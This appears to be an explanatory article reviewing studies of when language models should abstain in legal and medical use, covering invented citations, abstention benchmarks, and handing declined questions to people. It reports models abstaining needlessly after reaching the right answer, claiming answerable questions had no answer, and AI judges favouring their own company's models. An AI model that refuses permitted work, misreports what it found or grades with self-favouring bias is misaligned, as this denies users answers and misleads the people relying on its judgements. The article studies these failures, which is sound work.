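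Kalai and colleagues' safeguard involves asking one model twice. Two different models are less likely to repeat the same mistake, but they still agreed on a wrong holding in about one item in eleven. Another pair, GLM and pplx-decider, gave 12.8 wrong citations per hundred items at about a ninth of the cost of using Gemini.

Firms that can't send client documents to an outside company need a model that runs on their own computers. Demir trained Qwen3-8B for this on 10,000 CaseHOLD items, which took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. He trained one version to match Jev's probabilities and another on the right answers.

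| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy with "none of these" | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when the right one was listed | Wrong citations per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 16.6 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 19.3 |
| Trained on the right answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 20.2 |

The untrained model gave fewer wrong citations than any of the ten models in the main test, but only because it declined most of the items. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, so a buyer also needs to know how often the model abstains needlessly. Training on the right answers led to slightly more wrong citations than copying Jev but far fewer needless reviews, and it was the better choice unless k was above about 14.

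### Asking for citations from memory

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting cases gives it no list to choose from. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) contains about 24,000 test questions built from 1,000 American court opinions. In the hardest tasks, the model reads a legal question based on an opinion and has to name the authorities the court cited, without access to a database. None of the 21 models tested scored above 7 out of 100 on these tasks.

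Chen and colleagues then told three small open models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation, and to say they could not verify it. The misleading answer rate is the share of poor responses that still name a specific authority.

| Model | Misleading answer rate, original prompt | Misleading answer rate, told not to guess | Abstained when told not to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
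| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

With the instruction, two of the models gave far fewer misleading answers, but their citations were almost never right with either prompt. A model with accuracy that low should decline almost every question under any realistic penalty, yet even Llama answered more than 60% of them. A firm that measured only the drop in misleading answers might think the instruction had made the tool usable, but the tool would still need a database of cases.

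The test may overstate how many citations were harmful because it counts a citation as wrong if the court did not use it, even though some of those cases exist and may be relevant. Someone would have to look up each case to separate the invented ones from real alternatives.

Models did much better at checking citations they were given than at recalling citations. Scores ranged from 41 to 76 for finding errors in a citation and from 67 to 96 for judging whether a named case was the right one. A legal test should report recall and checking separately, because a model that is useless for recalling citations may still be helpful for checking them.

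### Medical questions with missing details

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) describes *MedAbstain*, which presents questions from two medical exam collections in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key detail removed, and one with both changes. Comparing the versions can separate the effect of missing information from the effect of offering the option to abstain.

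Offering the models an option to abstain affected their uncertainty much more than removing a fact about the patient did. This is a problem for hospitals, where a missing fact about a patient should matter more than an extra line in the prompt. Showing the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step barely changed how often they abstained.

Human annotators then judged a sample of questions with missing details and thought that abstaining was right for 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where it should have, and 71.43% of all its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them appropriately.

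The model's clearest failure was answering 33 of the 38 questions it should have declined. It declined seven of the 49 questions, five of them correctly, but someone declining seven at random would also have been right about five times. Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the model chose well, although Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains without need.

In an older study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 24,542 short questions with "I do not know" among the options. If a model abstains when it is likely to be wrong, it should answer more often in the medical specialties where it is more accurate. The correlation between answer rate and accuracy across specialties was 0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4, and neither was statistically significant.

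The lack of a statistically significant correlation is weak evidence that abstention was uninformative. The reported significance levels imply that the comparison covered only about 14 specialties, so even a moderate correlation like GPT-4's could fail to reach significance.

The same study has better evidence from individual questions. Of the 22,000 questions with numerical answers, GPT-4 and Claude both answered 13,867, and GPT-4 got 59.5% of these right. GPT-4 also answered 7,348 that Claude declined, and got 51.5% of those right. The questions Claude declined were therefore somewhat harder on average, but the difference is small given that Claude left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

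A hospital should look for the link question by question, as in the third step of the test. Comparing specialties can still reveal a ward where the model answers often and is often wrong.

### Who grades the replies

A program can grade multiple-choice answers, but someone has to judge whether a free-text reply was cautious enough. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and collected replies from four models. A good reply would point out the missing information, ask for it or qualify the advice.

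Four AI judges and two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 replies. The judges accepted between 66% and 84% of them. One clinician accepted 52%, fewer than any judge did, and the other accepted 70%, which was within the judges' range. A hospital should have at least two clinicians grade a sample and settle their disagreements before it relies on an AI judge to grade the rest.

Judges can also favour models from their own company. Afrasyab found this effect after adjusting for each judge's overall leniency. It was about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5, enough to change which model seemed safest.

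Deleting text automatically also produced some poor test questions. Of the 33 different shortened messages in the sample, 14 could still be answered, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. A clinician should check that each deletion removes something the answer depends on.

Even a fairly accurate judge can overstate a low abstention rate. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model as a judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If a model abstains on 10% of questions and such a judge mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, the measured abstention rate will be almost 20%.

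### Abstention as a habit

A model may abstain because the prompt looks like one where people usually abstain, whether or not its answer is uncertain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding "Unknown" to the options for logic questions whose answer was always "true" or "false". Three small commercial models abstained on 34.5% of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

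Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. In one reply, the model said it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues argue that the models have learned to imitate the form of abstention. The reply also fits a simpler explanation, that the model was unsure and used the only option left to express doubt.

When the researchers removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the models probably worked out about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Answering at 66% accuracy raises the expected score when λ = 1 but not when λ is 2 or more. For a hospital that sets a high penalty, these abstentions were reasonable as a group, even though many withheld right answers.

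Other results are stronger evidence of a habit. A separate program read the models' reasoning and judged that, on 41% of the declined questions, the models had reached the right conclusion before choosing "Unknown". When the models had to say whether they had been unable to answer or the question had no answer, they said it had no answer at least 94.6% of the time, even though all of these questions had answers.

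Needless abstention was rare on medical multiple-choice questions. With the same extra option, the three models declined to answer between 0.6% and 2.5% of MedQA questions. A low rate on exam questions therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to a nurse's yes-or-no question about whether a drug is safe. Needless abstention was also much less common in the larger versions of Google's Gemma 4 than in the smaller ones.

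Training can also make a model answer when it should abstain. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 collections, that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on false premises and others lack a necessary fact, such as a question about a dog's dose that gives the amount per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the versions they were trained from.

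More room to reason made these models' answers more accurate, but usually made abstention worse or left it unchanged. Doubt often appeared in their reasoning but not in the final answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. MedAbstain found a smaller effect in the same direction when Qwen models used their reasoning mode. A hospital should test a model at the reasoning setting it will use, because results from a faster setting may not apply.

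### Changing the wording and the subject

A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 8,742 medical questions. They then relabeled or reordered the options, or turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question. The table shows how often four of the models changed their answer.

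| Model | New labels | New order | Separate yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3-27B | 2.5% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Jev 1.14 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 6.3% | 12.4% |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 6.4% | 16.6% | 33.9% |

Reordering the answer options changed a sixth of Baichuan's answers, but its accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have missed nearly all of the changes. The hospital could send a question to a pharmacist whenever the model's answer depends on the order of the options.

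Consistent models did not always abstain well. Du and colleagues found that most of the 23 models, including some of the most accurate and consistent, had difficulty recognising when the right answer was missing.

The subject of the questions matters at least as much as the wording. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) makes questions unanswerable by pooling the answers to several of them and removing some of the right ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% of the unanswerable questions about long reading passages, 31% on a general knowledge exam and 54% on a medical exam with images. It had the lowest rate on every test, while the Qwen models answered 90% to 100%. Gemini's medical rate is about three times its reading rate, so a vendor that quoted only the reading figure to a hospital would understate the risk.

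A model may also have seen public test questions in its training data. To check, Demir gave the models each case's citation without the passage. Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it had learned a lot of case law. When he replaced the names and citations with invented ones, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points across the ten models. The main results therefore don't depend much on recognising the case. A firm can run the same check, or write questions from decisions published after the model's training ended.

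### What happens to the declined questions

A declined question still needs an answer, and the person or model that gives it can make mistakes. When Mohamadi and colleagues passed declined competition mathematics problems to models that abstain less often, the share of all problems answered correctly rose from 62.85% to 89.97%, and the share answered wrongly rose from 2.75% to 9.96%.

The bolder models were right on 79% of the problems they took over, so using all of them is worthwhile only if λ is below about 3.8. Looking at what each model adds is more useful. These figures are per hundred problems, calculated from the published results.

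| Next model in the sequence | Extra right answers | Extra wrong answers | Right, of the newly answered | Worth adding if λ is below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with λ = 5 | 19.7 | 2.6 | 88% | 8 |
| Trained with λ = 2 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 84% | 5 |
| Trained with λ = 1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 73% | 3 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 32% | 0.5 |

The last model adds more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones, although it still raises total accuracy.

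A hospital or law firm can also give a person the questions the model declines. The next table shows the wrong answers per hundred problems if that person is right on a hypothetical 95% or 70% of the problems they receive.

| Who answers | Problems for the person | Wrong answers, person 95% right | Wrong answers, person 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious model, then the person | 34.4 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
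| Two most cautious models, then the person | 12.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Four models, then the person | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| All five models | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the person is reliable, errors are lowest when they take over as soon as the cautious model declines, but they then have to handle a third of the problems. If they are right only 70% of the time, it is better to let the bolder models try first. Going straight to the person beats the full cascade only if they are right on more than 79% of the problems the cautious model declines, which are the harder ones.

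None of these studies measured how well people answer the questions that a model declines. Demir counts each review as a cost but doesn't record whether the reviewer answered correctly. Avnat and colleagues asked two physicians and four medical students to answer 100 of their numerical questions. The six averaged 82% on the questions they chose to answer and 78% when they had to guess the rest. A pharmacist with a reference book and time to use it should do better, but a busy one may not, so the test should include the people who will answer the declined questions as well as the model.

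Handover also does not catch wrong answers that a model gives with confidence, because nothing prompts anyone to send those cases to a physician. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models graded answers to clinical questions and could abstain. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but the models did not do so consistently. A hospital should therefore check a random sample of the questions that the model did answer.

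Users may also ask again when a model declines to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by repeating each declined question to the same model until it answered or reached a limit. On logic puzzles, with up to 64 attempts, the correct answers of the model trained with λ = 1 rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Its wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. The gain was smaller in mathematics, where a model also trained with λ = 1 got 90.3% right with 16 attempts.

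The extra answers to the logic puzzles were right about 79% of the time, which is good enough at λ = 1 but too low at λ = 5. A nurse who repeats a declined question about a dose could get an answer that the hospital's penalty was meant to prevent. The tester should therefore ask each declined question several times. If the model often answers after first declining, the software can store the first abstention and suggest calling the pharmacist when someone asks the same question again.
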